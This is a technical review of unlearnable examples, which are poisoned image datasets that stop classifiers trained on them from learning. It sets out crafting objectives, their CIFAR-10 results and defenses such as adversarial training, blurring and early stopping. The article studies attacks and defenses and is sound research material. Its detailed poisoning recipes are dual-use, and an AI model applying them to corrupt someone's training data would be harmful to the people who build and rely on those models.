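When an attacker perturbs every training example, the defender has no clean majority to compare against. The attacker is often the data's owner, who wants to publish photographs without letting strangers train a useful model on them. Researchers call the perturbed images unlearnable examples. Their labels stay correct and the changes are too small to notice, but a network trained on these images does badly on clean ones.

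### Noise that makes every image too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimizing noise. Ordinary adversarial noise raises a network's loss on an image, and this noise lowers it. With $\delta_i$ as the change to image $i$, $\epsilon_p$ as the poison's radius and $\theta$ as the parameters of the attacker's surrogate, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\;\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

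The attacker optimizes the surrogate and the noise to reduce the same loss. On CIFAR-10, the attacker trains the surrogate for ten steps, adjusts each image's noise for twenty, and repeats until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. This takes about 60% of the computing time of a normal training run.

The poisons do harm because an example that the model already fits well contributes little to training. As in logistic regression, an example's effect on the weights shrinks as the model becomes more confident in its label, so an image whose label has a probability of 0.999 has about a hundredth of the effect of one at 0.9. Once the victim's network has learned to predict labels from the noise, the loss is close to zero and further training barely changes the network, even though it has learned little about cats or trucks. The low loss itself causes the damage here,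 whereas other attackers lower the loss of their poisons to get past a filter.

At a radius of 8, the noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.8% to 19.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.0% to 14.8% on CIFAR-100. Three other architectures trained with the same CIFAR-10 noise reached between 19% and 29%. A second version, which uses one noise pattern per class instead of one per image, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.4%.

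Updating the surrogate along with the noise seems to matter. Tao and colleagues tried a simpler attack that lowers each image's loss under a network already trained on clean data, and the victim model still reached 61% accuracy. That network already fits most of the images, so the noise has less loss to remove.

### Noise that plants another class

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, went in the opposite direction. They train a network on clean data, freeze its parameters $\theta^*$, and look for the noise that maximizes the loss:

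$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\;\ell(\theta^*;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

A class-targeted version instead minimizes $\ell(\theta^*;x_i+\delta_i,g(y_i))$, where $g$ assigns a fixed wrong class to each class. If $g$ maps "dog" to "cat", every dog picture gets faint features that a network associates with cats but keeps the label "dog". A network trained on these pictures learns that cat features mean "dog", and then labels clean pictures of cats as "dog".

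Error-maximizing poisons have a high loss only under the attacker's frozen network. The victim's ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of them but correctly classified only 6.2% of their clean originals. Accuracy on test images was 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When Fowl and colleagues relabeled each poisoned image with the class the frozen network predicted for it, test accuracy rose to 75.7%, which is good evidence for their explanation. A defender can't relabel images this way without the frozen network or clean data to train a similar one.

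Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues disagree about whether error-maximizing noise made separately for each image stops a network from learning. Huang and colleagues reported that it does not, but they used 20 optimization steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and applied random augmentation while crafting the noise. These differences in method may not fully explain the disagreement, but later measurements favor Fowl and colleagues. Tao and colleagues' class-targeted version of the noise, made with 100 steps, reduced accuracy to 15.7%. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured 11.2% accuracy with error-maximizing poisons and 24.2% with error-minimizing ones.

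### Why a loss filter can't help

If all 50,000 images are poisoned, any subset that a loss filter keeps is poisoned too. Discarding high-loss images leaves the ones that the network most easily fits by using the noise, and discarding low-loss images leaves a smaller poisoned dataset.

The trainer may not notice the problem, because many trainers test their model on images held out from the same dataset, which contain the same kind of noise. For error-minimizing noise, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured 99.99% accuracy on such held-out images but 10.0% on clean images. The trainer needs test images from another source to see this drop in accuracy.

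A defender can still use losses to detect that a dataset as a whole is suspicious. A linear classifier can fit only 46.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but it fits 99.99% of them once error-minimizing noise is added and 82.5% with error-maximizing noise. Zhu and colleagues train a very simple model and treat an accuracy above 70% as a sign of poisoning. This test gives the defender a reason to distrust the data, but not a way to learn from it.

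### Training on the worst nearby image

With $\tilde x_i=x_i+\delta_i$ as the poisoned image and $\epsilon_t$ as the trainer's radius, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_t}\;\ell(\theta;\,\tilde x_i+v_i,\,y_i)$$

For each image in a batch, the trainer starts from a random point within the radius, takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, and then updates the network on the result. Researchers developed the method to defend against attackers who perturb images at test time. Tao and colleagues argue for also using it on poisoned data.

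Suppose the attacker's radius is no larger than the trainer's, so $\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p\le\epsilon_t$. The original image is $x_i=\tilde x_i-\delta_i$, so $v_i=-\delta_i$ is one of the changes that the trainer is allowed to consider. A maximum is at least as large as any of the values it covers, and therefore

$$\ell(\theta;\,x_i,\,y_i)\;\le\;\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_t}\;\ell(\theta;\,\tilde x_i+v_i,\,y_i)$$

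Averaging over the images gives the same inequality for the whole dataset. It holds for every network and every poison within the radius. By lowering the worst-case loss on the poisoned images, the trainer also lowers an upper bound on the loss on the original images, without ever seeing them.

Tao and colleagues state this for probability distributions instead of finite datasets. They measure the distance between two distributions by the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Roughly, this is the farthest that any input has to move when one rearranges the first distribution into the second as economically as possible, with changes of label forbidden. If the poisoned distribution $\hat{\mathcal D}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the clean distribution $\mathcal D$, then for any classifier $f$

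$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)\;\le\;\max_{\mathcal D'\in\mathcal B(\hat{\mathcal D},\,\epsilon)}\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal D')\;=\;\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal D})$$

Here $\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}$ is the expected ordinary loss, $\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected worst-case loss, and $\mathcal B(\hat{\mathcal D},\epsilon)$ contains all distributions within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. The inequality holds because distance is symmetric, so if $\hat{\mathcal D}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\mathcal D$, then $\mathcal D$ is in the set the maximum is taken over. The equality holds because the most damaging distribution in that set moves each input to its worst nearby point.

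### What the bound leaves open

A low bound on the loss is useful, but the argument doesn't show that training can reach one. If the average worst-case loss stays at 1.5, the loss on the originals can also be as high as 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the right label. An attacker could therefore try to keep the worst-case loss high. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes a poison that makes images of different classes share features and so does harm even when the trainer's radius is at least as large as the attacker's.

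Trainers may also underestimate the maximum loss, because a few gradient steps find a nearby image with a high loss but not necessarily the highest. And a network with a low loss on the original training images may still generalize poorly to new ones. Tao and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest training methods with certified bounds for the first.

If the poison's radius is larger than the trainer's, the original may lie outside the search region and the inequality can fail. Zhu and colleagues proved that if noise of radius $\epsilon$ is enough to make a dataset separable by a linear classifier, then noise of radius $\epsilon+\epsilon_t$ can keep it separable at every point that a trainer with radius $\epsilon_t$ might search, so the trainer can't destroy the shortcut. On CIFAR-10, a random pattern of radius 8 for each class let a linear classifier classify 49,963 of the 50,000 images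 correctly. Noise of radius 16 could therefore preserve a nearly perfect shortcut against a trainer with a radius of 8.

They also prove that an attacker with four times the trainer's radius can always find such noise if the images have enough pixels. The theorem doesn't formally cover the usual experiments, because CIFAR-10 images have so few pixels that its condition holds only when the trainer's radius is about 48 or more.

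A larger radius does not guarantee a successful attack. When Huang and colleagues raised the radius of their noise to 24 against a trainer with a radius of 8, accuracy fell only from about 85% to 79%. They built their noise to minimize the ordinary loss, and attackers have since built noise for the adversarial objective.

Adversarial training can also help when the trainer's radius is smaller than the bound requires. Zhu and colleagues applied error-minimizing noise of radius 8 to CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained networks on the result at different radii, without the usual cropping and flipping. Accuracy was 10% at a trainer's radius of 2 and 19% at 3, then jumped to 70% at 4. It peaked at 77% at a radius of 6 and fell to 62% at 16. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) suggests that this works because small changes to the poisoned images still raise the loss sharply, which gives an adversarial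 trainer something to learn from.

### Recovering what the noise hid

The main comparison in Tao and colleagues' paper used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8 for both the poisoning and the adversarial training. All the training images were perturbed, and the table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 85.2% |
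| Noise from a trained generator network | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Features of a wrong class, separate noise per image | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Loss lowered under a finished network, separate noise per image | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Features of a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| Loss lowered under a finished network, one pattern per class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

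Adversarial training gave nearly the same accuracy with every kind of poison as with clean data. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences of one or two points within the last column may be due to chance. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result for their class-targeted poison, with an average accuracy of 83.0% over five runs. None of the other defenses they tried, which included mixup, random noise and noisy gradients, got above 25%.

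The search for the worst point is essential. When Tao and colleagues instead added random noise of the same radius to the images, accuracy stayed below 28% for every poison except the one under which standard training had already reached 61% accuracy.

A mathematical model in their paper helps explain why adversarial training recovers accuracy but also loses some. Each input has one strong feature with a mean of 1 or −1 and many weak features with means of 0.01 or −0.01, depending on the label. Every feature varies randomly around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak features, the best ordinary classifier is 98.7% accurate by their formulas, because the weak features add up. An attacker with a radius of 0.02 can reverse the mean of every weak feature. The best classifier for the poisoned data then relies on the reversed features and gets only 9% of clean inputs right.

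An adversarial trainer with the same radius can also reverse any weak feature, so the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy ignores them all. It uses only the strong feature and gets 84% right, with or without this poison. It loses 15 points of accuracy because the weak features carry real information, even though they can be reversed.

### The price

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about nine points, and it can lower accuracy far more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet. Their class-targeted poison had reduced a smaller network to 1.5% on that dataset, so a defended model would probably still be much better than an undefended one. But a trainer who isn't sure that the data is poisoned has to weigh the certain drop in accuracy from adversarial training against the possible damage from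 poisoning.

Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Tao and colleagues' trainer takes seven search steps for each update, so it needs about eight gradient calculations where standard training needs one. Making the poison can take much less time. Their random class patterns took six seconds to generate for the whole of CIFAR-10, and the poisons that needed only an ordinary trained classifier took less than 40 minutes, but the noise from a trained generator network took about five days.

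Later researchers still hold this view. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) call adversarial training partially effective and note that it reduces clean accuracy more when the trainer has to match a larger radius. They and others look for less demanding ways to destroy the noise, such as compressing the images or altering their colors.

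Some poisons also fail if the trainer relies less on labels. In contrastive learning, a network first learns which pairs of altered images come from the same photograph, then uses labels only to train a final layer. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) found in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise reached 89.0% accuracy, close to the 91.3% it reached when trained on clean data. Error-maximizing noise lowered accuracy to between 41% and 48%.

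### A few clean images undo most of the damage

All these results are for an attacker who perturbs the whole training set. Huang and colleagues perturbed only part of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on all the images with one trained on only the clean images.

| Share of images perturbed | Trained on the clean images only | Trained on all the images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
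| 40% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| 100% | no clean images | 19.9% |

Accuracy falls by 67 points between the last two rows. The clean images keep a high loss until the network learns real features, so they continue to drive training after the perturbed images have stopped contributing.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to ruin a model has to control almost all of its training data. An owner who only wants to keep personal images from being useful does better, since adding 40,000 perturbed images to 10,000 clean ones improved accuracy by less than three points. Fowl and colleagues similarly found that error-maximizing poisons improved accuracy by three points when they made up 90% of the data and made almost no difference at 50%.

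An owner who controls all the images of one class can protect that class even in a mostly clean dataset. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset. The trained model recognized those 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of these people showed the same person, because it had learned to describe faces from the other people's photographs.

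Filtering also becomes possible again when only part of the dataset is poisoned. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes a defense that estimates a perturbation for every image and trains a classifier on images with these perturbations added. The classifier is much more accurate on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, so the defender can separate the two and purify only the poisoned images.

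Newer poisons have not changed the results much at small radii. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still finds that existing methods protect less when only part of the data is perturbed. The best result in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) is a slight drop below clean training when 10% to 30% of the data is poisoned.

### Aiming for a bad model

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) is the most direct attempt to do harm by poisoning only part of the training data. Yu and Sakuma suspect that the two levels of the usual bilevel problem conflict once the victim has clean data, because the victim's training lowers the loss on clean examples while the attacker tries to raise it on other examples from the same source.

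Their attack avoids the conflict by choosing a bad model in advance, much as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did with decoy parameters for linear classifiers. The attacker gives random wrong labels to the images that will later carry the poison and trains a destination model on them together with some clean data. A second model trains on the same images with correct labels and perturbations. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the perturbations to reduce

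$$\frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

where $\theta^{\text{des}}_t$ and $\theta_t$ are the parameters of the destination model and the poisoned model at step $t$. The denominator keeps the objective from fading late in training, when the parameters barely move.

With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack reduced accuracy to 60.2%, while seven older attacks left it between 86% and 94%. With 40% poisoned, the attack reduced accuracy to 72.0%, or to 71.5% if the attacker knew exactly which clean images the victim had. Huang and colleagues' network reached 92.6% using only the clean 60% of the dataset, so a victim who could identify the poisons would do better to discard them.

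The attack needs a radius of 25, about three times the usual one. At a radius of 8, accuracy stayed above 90% even with 80% of the images poisoned. The attack also needs to poison a large share of the data, since accuracy was still 88.4% with 20% poisoned at a radius of 25.

Adversarial training helped little, raising accuracy from 72.0% to 74.1% with 40% poison and from 60.2% to 63.4% with 80%. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only if the trainer uses a radius of at least 25. Huang and colleagues had trouble getting adversarial training to converge on CIFAR-10 even at a radius of 16.

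A much simpler defense identified the poisoned source in every test. Yu and Sakuma assume that the victim collects data from several sources, some poisoned throughout and the others clean. The victim trains a separate model on each source and tests them all on clean images, where a model trained only on poisoned images does very badly. An owner could get around this by mixing clean and poisoned images within one source, but would then give away some usable data.

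## Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, but the attackers in those tests had not planned for it. Later attackers did. Most used noise with a larger radius than the trainer's, where the upper bound on the loss doesn't apply. A few stayed within the trainer's radius and looked for harm that the bound doesn't rule out.

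As before, the attacker perturbs every training image and leaves the labels correct. All radii are in brightness steps out of 255, and most figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Noise that holds up under the trainer's search

Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on the poisoned image itself, but an adversarial trainer can still find high losses nearby. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* shows the effect in training curves: the larger the trainer's radius, the closer the loss on poisoned images comes to the loss on clean ones. Fu, He and colleagues, who wrote the paper, therefore lower the loss at the worst point that the trainer can find. If $\rho$ is the radius they expect the trainer to use, the objective is

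$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\;\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\;\ell\big(\theta;\,t(x_i+\delta_i)+v_i,\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum represents the trainer's search, and $t$ is a random crop or flip. The attacker adjusts the noise $\delta_i$ and the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ so that the loss stays low after both the transformation and the search. For each update to the noise, the attacker draws five random transformations, runs the trainer's search on each result, and computes the gradient for $\delta_i$ with the $v_i$ from that search held fixed. Because of these nested searches, the noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours to craft, compared with about 24 minutes for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

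The poison's radius $\epsilon_p$ has to be larger than $\rho$. Otherwise the trainer can undo the noise, as in the proof of the upper bound, and the worst-case loss can't fall below the loss on the clean image.

With a poison radius of 8 and a trainer's radius of 4, adversarial training reached 89.5% accuracy on clean data, 88.6% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, and 48.2% with the new noise. When Fu and colleagues doubled both radii, the new noise reduced accuracy from 84.8% to 36.4%. On CIFAR-100, with radii of 8 and 4, it reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 27.1%.

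It was essential to craft the noise with random crops and flips. Noise crafted without them had no effect on a model trained with them, which reached 89.4% accuracy. The poisons in *Witches' Brew* also had to be crafted this way to remain effective under cropping.

The attacker also has to guess the trainer's radius. Against a trainer with a radius of 4, noise crafted for a radius of 3 worked as well as noise crafted for 4, but noise crafted for 2 left accuracy at 75.1%, and noise crafted for 1 left it at 86.3%. Guessing too high weakens the attack less. Noise crafted for a radius of 4 still reduced accuracy under standard training to 27.1%, compared with 15.2% for noise crafted without accounting for adversarial training. Fu and colleagues suggest setting $\rho$ to half the poison's radius.

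The attack is also weaker against some networks. Noise crafted on ResNet-18 transferred well to larger ResNets but hardly affected DenseNet-121, which reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.3% on clean data. DenseNet-121 did lose 17 points with radii of 16 and 8.

### A robust surrogate matters more than robust noise

The attacker uses the trainer's search in two steps of the crafting procedure, updating the surrogate and updating the noise. In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed the search from each step in turn, with a poison radius of 8 and a trainer's radius of 4.

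| Perturbation while updating the surrogate | Perturbation while updating the noise | Victim's accuracy | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 46.7% | 22 hours |
| None | Worst-case | 88.3% | 15 hours |
| Worst-case | None | 37.9% | 6 hours |
| Worst-case | Random | 30.3% | 6 hours |

The attack depends almost entirely on using an adversarially trained surrogate. Searching for the worst point while adjusting the noise made the attack both weaker and slower. Geiping and colleagues had seen something similar with targeted poisons.

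Liu and colleagues suspect that the worst-case perturbations are too similar, so the noise becomes specialized in resisting them. They replace the worst-case $v_i$ with a random one within the same radius, which trains the noise against more varied perturbations. They call the result stable error-minimizing noise. In their main comparison, it reduced accuracy to 31.9%, compared with 48.2% for Fu and colleagues' version. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 20.3% and 27.1%.

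The stable noise still depends on a good guess at the trainer's radius. Liu and colleagues say a wrong guess weakens the poison only slightly, but some of their own results show a large effect. Against a trainer with a radius of 4, the victim's accuracy was 31.9% when the random perturbations had the same radius, 62.1% when they had a radius of 3, 35.6% at 2 and 67.5% at 1. There is no obvious reason for the poison to work so much worse at 3 than at 2, so results probably vary a good deal from run to run.

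### Robust features of the wrong class

Error-minimizing noise leaves the victim model with little to learn. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) instead tried to teach the model something false, as Fowl and colleagues had done by adding faint cat features to pictures of dogs. Wang and colleagues thought adversarial training had defeated that earlier poison because its cat features came from an ordinary network, which relies on many patterns that an adversarially trained network ignores.

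Their attack, ADVIN, takes its features from an adversarially trained source network. Let $g(y)$ be the next class after $y$ in a fixed cycle. The attacker alternates between two steps:

$$\delta_i\leftarrow\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\ell\big(\theta_s;\,x_i+\delta,\,g(y_i)\big)$$

$$\theta_s\leftarrow\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\max_{v_i}\;\ell\big(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i+v_i,\,g(y_i)\big)$$

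The first step gives each image features that the source network $\theta_s$ currently associates with the next class. The second step adversarially trains the source network to classify the poisoned images as that class. The attacker stops when the network classifies 99% of them that way, which usually takes less time than one training epoch, and then publishes the images with their original labels.

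Wang and colleagues found that the attack works only if every image of a class receives features of the same wrong class. Choosing the wrong class separately for each image didn't work, whether they picked it at random or used the most or least likely class. Training the source network from scratch, in alternation with the noise, also helped. The victim's accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images was 0.6% with this procedure, compared with 31.4% when the source was an already trained robust network.

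The main test used a poison radius of 32 and a trainer's radius of 8. ADVIN lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 85.1% to 56.5%. Some of this drop comes from the large radius, since plain error-minimizing noise of the same size lowered accuracy to 73.4%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the plain noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images more than ADVIN did. Two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, did no better against ADVIN than the standard form.

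Wang and colleagues point out that the victim's accuracy on perturbed training images rose above 95%, so the trainer would think training had gone well. An experienced trainer might instead suspect a shortcut in the data, because the same network reached only about 70% on clean CIFAR-10.

### Comparing the radii

The table sets the poison's radius beside the trainer's. The last two columns give accuracy on unperturbed test images after adversarial training.

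| Attack | Poison's radius | Trainer's radius | Ratio | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 8 | 4 | 2 | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 16 | 8 | 2 | 84.8% | 36.4% |
| Stable error-minimizing noise | 8 | 4 | 2 | 89.5% | 31.9% |
| ADVIN | 32 | 8 | 4 | 85.1% | 56.5% |
| ADVIN | 32 | 16 | 2 | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| ADVIN | 32 | 32 | 1 | 34.5% | 32.5% |

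Every large drop in the table occurs where the poison's radius is at least twice the trainer's. *Better Safe Than Sorry* doesn't guarantee protection in such cases, so these attacks don't refute its guarantee. They show that a trainer who uses a radius of 4 out of habit has little protection against a poisoner who uses a radius of 8.

A ratio of 2 isn't enough by itself to lower accuracy much. ADVIN barely lowered ordinary accuracy at that ratio, while robust error-minimizing noise lowered it by 48 points at radii of 16 and 8. Fu and colleagues crafted their noise for the radius the trainer used. Wang and colleagues don't describe recrafting ADVIN for each trainer's radius, so a version built against a radius of 16 might do better than the one in the table.

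### Hypocritical perturbations raise accuracy and lower robustness

The guarantee limits the loss on ordinary images but doesn't cover resistance to test-time attacks, which is the reason most people use adversarial training. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also written *Better Safe Than Sorry*, attacked this resistance in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*

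The poison designed by Tao and colleagues makes every image look more like its own class. The attacker adversarially trains a network for only ten epochs with a small radius of 2, then shifts each image within a radius of 8 to lower this network's loss on it. Tao and colleagues call these changes hypocritical perturbations because they strengthen features that seem helpful but that a test-time attacker can easily reverse.

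The example with one strong feature and 40,000 weak ones, from their earlier paper, shows how this works. The attacker and the trainer again have a radius of 0.02. For an input with a positive label, the events run as follows:

1. The attacker raises the mean of every weak feature from 0.01 to 0.03.
2. The trainer's search lowers each one by 0.02, which leaves 0.01.
3. The weak features now look to the trainer exactly as they would in ordinary training on clean data, so the trained classifier relies on them.
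4. At test time, another attacker with a radius of 0.02 lowers the weak features of a clean input from 0.01 to −0.01.

The classifier is 98.7% accurate on clean inputs but about 9% on attacked ones. Adversarial training on clean data would have produced a classifier that does not use the weak features and is 84% accurate on attacked inputs.

On CIFAR-10, with both radii at 8, the poison raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 82.2% to 88.1%. It lowered robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classified correctly under a strong test-time attack of radius 8, from 47.0% to 35.4%. Five other architectures lost 12 to 14 points of robust accuracy under a weaker test-time attack. None of the older poisons that Tao and colleagues tried lowered robust accuracy by more than about two points.

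Whether this is an attack depends on what the trainer wants. A trainer who uses adversarial training only to recover accuracy from a poisoned dataset benefits, because ordinary accuracy rises by six points. But that rise hides the damage to robustness from a trainer who needs a classifier that resists adversarial inputs.

Tao and colleagues counter these poisons by training with a larger radius. If the poisoner moved an image by at most $\epsilon$ and a test-time attacker moves the original by at most $\epsilon$, the attacked input lies within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned one, so training with a radius of $2\epsilon$ covers it. In the example with weak features, a radius of 0.03 is enough because it reduces their means to zero.

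On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14 worked best. Compared with training on clean data at the usual radius, robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 48.6%, and ordinary accuracy was about two points lower, at 80.0%. A similar increase in radius lowers ordinary accuracy far more on clean data, as the ADVIN table shows. The drop is probably smaller on poisoned data because the poison itself makes the classes easier to tell apart. Finding the best radius meant repeating a slow training procedure several times.

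### Making the classes hard to tell apart

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, attacked ordinary accuracy with perturbations no larger than the trainer's radius. They challenged what they described as a consensus that poison can hardly harm an adversarially trained model when the trainer's radius is at least as large as the attacker's.

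The upper bound is only useful if training can make the worst-case loss on the poisoned images small. Wen and colleagues try to prevent this by giving images of different classes similar features, which they call entangled features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes two versions. If $h(x)$ is the surrogate's description of an image and $\mu_y$ is the average description for class $y$, the first version pushes each image away from its own class:

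$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\;\big\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big\|$$

The second pulls it toward the nearest other class $y'$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_p}\;\big\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y'}\big\|$$

With ADVIN and error-minimizing noise, the network can learn an easy rule that fails on clean images. Entangled features provide no such rule, so the poisoned images should be harder to fit than clean ones. A trainer who knows the usual loss on similar clean data would therefore have reason to be suspicious.

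There is a limit to how much harm any poison can do from within the trainer's radius. Suppose both radii are $\epsilon$ and $\tilde x$ is the poisoned version of $x$. Every point that the trainer searches lies within $2\epsilon$ of the original, so for any network

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;\tilde x+v,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le2\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+v,y)$$

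Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimizes the average of the middle term. If it succeeds, the loss on the original images can be no higher than the lowest worst-case loss that training on clean data could reach with twice the radius. The attacker can therefore make the trainer's task at most about as hard as doubling the radius would. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the radius from 8 to 16 on clean data lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 67.9%. The argument concerns losses on training images, and accuracy on new images could fall further, but it suggests that accuracy would drop moderately rather than fall to the level of guessing.

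Wen and colleagues report that the attack also works against trainers with an even larger radius, on partly poisoned datasets, on unseen architectures, and against ensemble and adaptive defenses. They combine it with a poison aimed at standard training, so that one dataset can harm both standard and adversarial training.

### Raising the error of the best possible classifier

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, also make the classes overlap, but they start from a statistical quantity. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best classifier that could exist for a given distribution of data. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, so they estimate it from the sample:

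$$\hat\beta=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{c}\;\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)}$$

The function $s$ measures the similarity of two images, using their ResNet-18 features if they are photographs. For each image, $\hat\beta$ weights the labels of the other images by their similarity to it. If the others all have the same label, the image adds nothing to $\hat\beta$. If their weight is split evenly between two labels, it adds $1/(2n)$. The attacker follows the gradient of $\hat\beta$ to move the images within a radius of 8. On CIFAR-10, this raised $\hat\beta$ from 0.06 to 0.25.

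With standard training, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 28.1%. The poisons also lowered accuracy when mixed with an equal number of clean images. A network trained only on the clean half reached 91.2% accuracy. Adding error-minimizing poisons for the other half raised this to 92.5%, but adding Zhang and colleagues' poisons lowered it to 69.7%. Few poisons at this radius have reduced accuracy that much when half the training images were clean.

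Adversarial training brought accuracy on the fully poisoned dataset back up to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that this is 21.5 points below standard training on the original images. But adversarial training on clean data at a radius of 8 reaches only 82% to 85% in the papers by Fu, Wang and Tao and their colleagues, so the poison itself might account for only 8 to 11 of the 21.5 points. The main text doesn't give the radius used for adversarial training, so we can't tell whether the attack succeeded inside or outside the guarantee.

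The word "provably" in the title refers to a theorem that the Bayes error estimate won't go down if the steps are small enough. The theorem concerns the poisoned images, but the victim will use the model on clean ones. An estimate of 0.25 would allow a classifier to get 75% of the poisoned images right, while the standard network got only 28% of clean images right. The Bayes error seems a good guide for crafting the noise, but it doesn't predict how much damage the noise will do.

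### What the trainer can do in reply

The simplest defense is to train with a radius as large as the poison's, but this lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on clean images, raising the radius from 4 to 8 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 84.8% on CIFAR-10, from 64.5% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.6% to 53.1% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The defense is useless against noise of radius 32, because a network trained at that radius on clean CIFAR-10 classifies only a third of the test images correctly. However, a larger radius also makes the attacker's noise more visible, since a change of 32 steps is an eighth of the brightness range.

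Trainers can also blur the images before adversarial training by replacing each pixel with the average of its neighborhood. With a poison radius of 16 and a trainer's radius of 8, this raised the accuracy of models trained on data with robust error-minimizing noise from 36.4% to 68.7%. It also lowered the accuracy of models trained on clean data from 84.8% to 74.7%, leaving a gap of six points between the two. Blurring helped much less at a trainer's radius of 2, where it raised accuracy on the poisoned data from 26.3% to 28.6%.

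Liu and colleagues report that their stable noise resists the same filters, but they tested this only with a trainer's radius of 2, where the filters hadn't helped against Fu and colleagues' noise either. An attacker could counter blurring by applying it along with the random crops and flips while crafting the noise, but neither group tested this.

Tao and colleagues also tested adversarial training at the usual radius against hypocritical perturbations, adding random noise, Gaussian smoothing, cutout or an automatic augmentation scheme. Smoothing worked best, raising robust accuracy from 35.4% to 40.1%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by four points. The automatic scheme didn't help. Enlarging the radius was more effective than any of these, with a robust accuracy of 48.6%.

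Liu and colleagues tested early stopping against the stable noise, ending training based on accuracy on a validation set, the images set aside for checking progress. When at least half of those images were clean, early stopping raised accuracy from 31.9% to 57.5% in most runs. With fewer clean images, accuracy mostly stayed near 32%.

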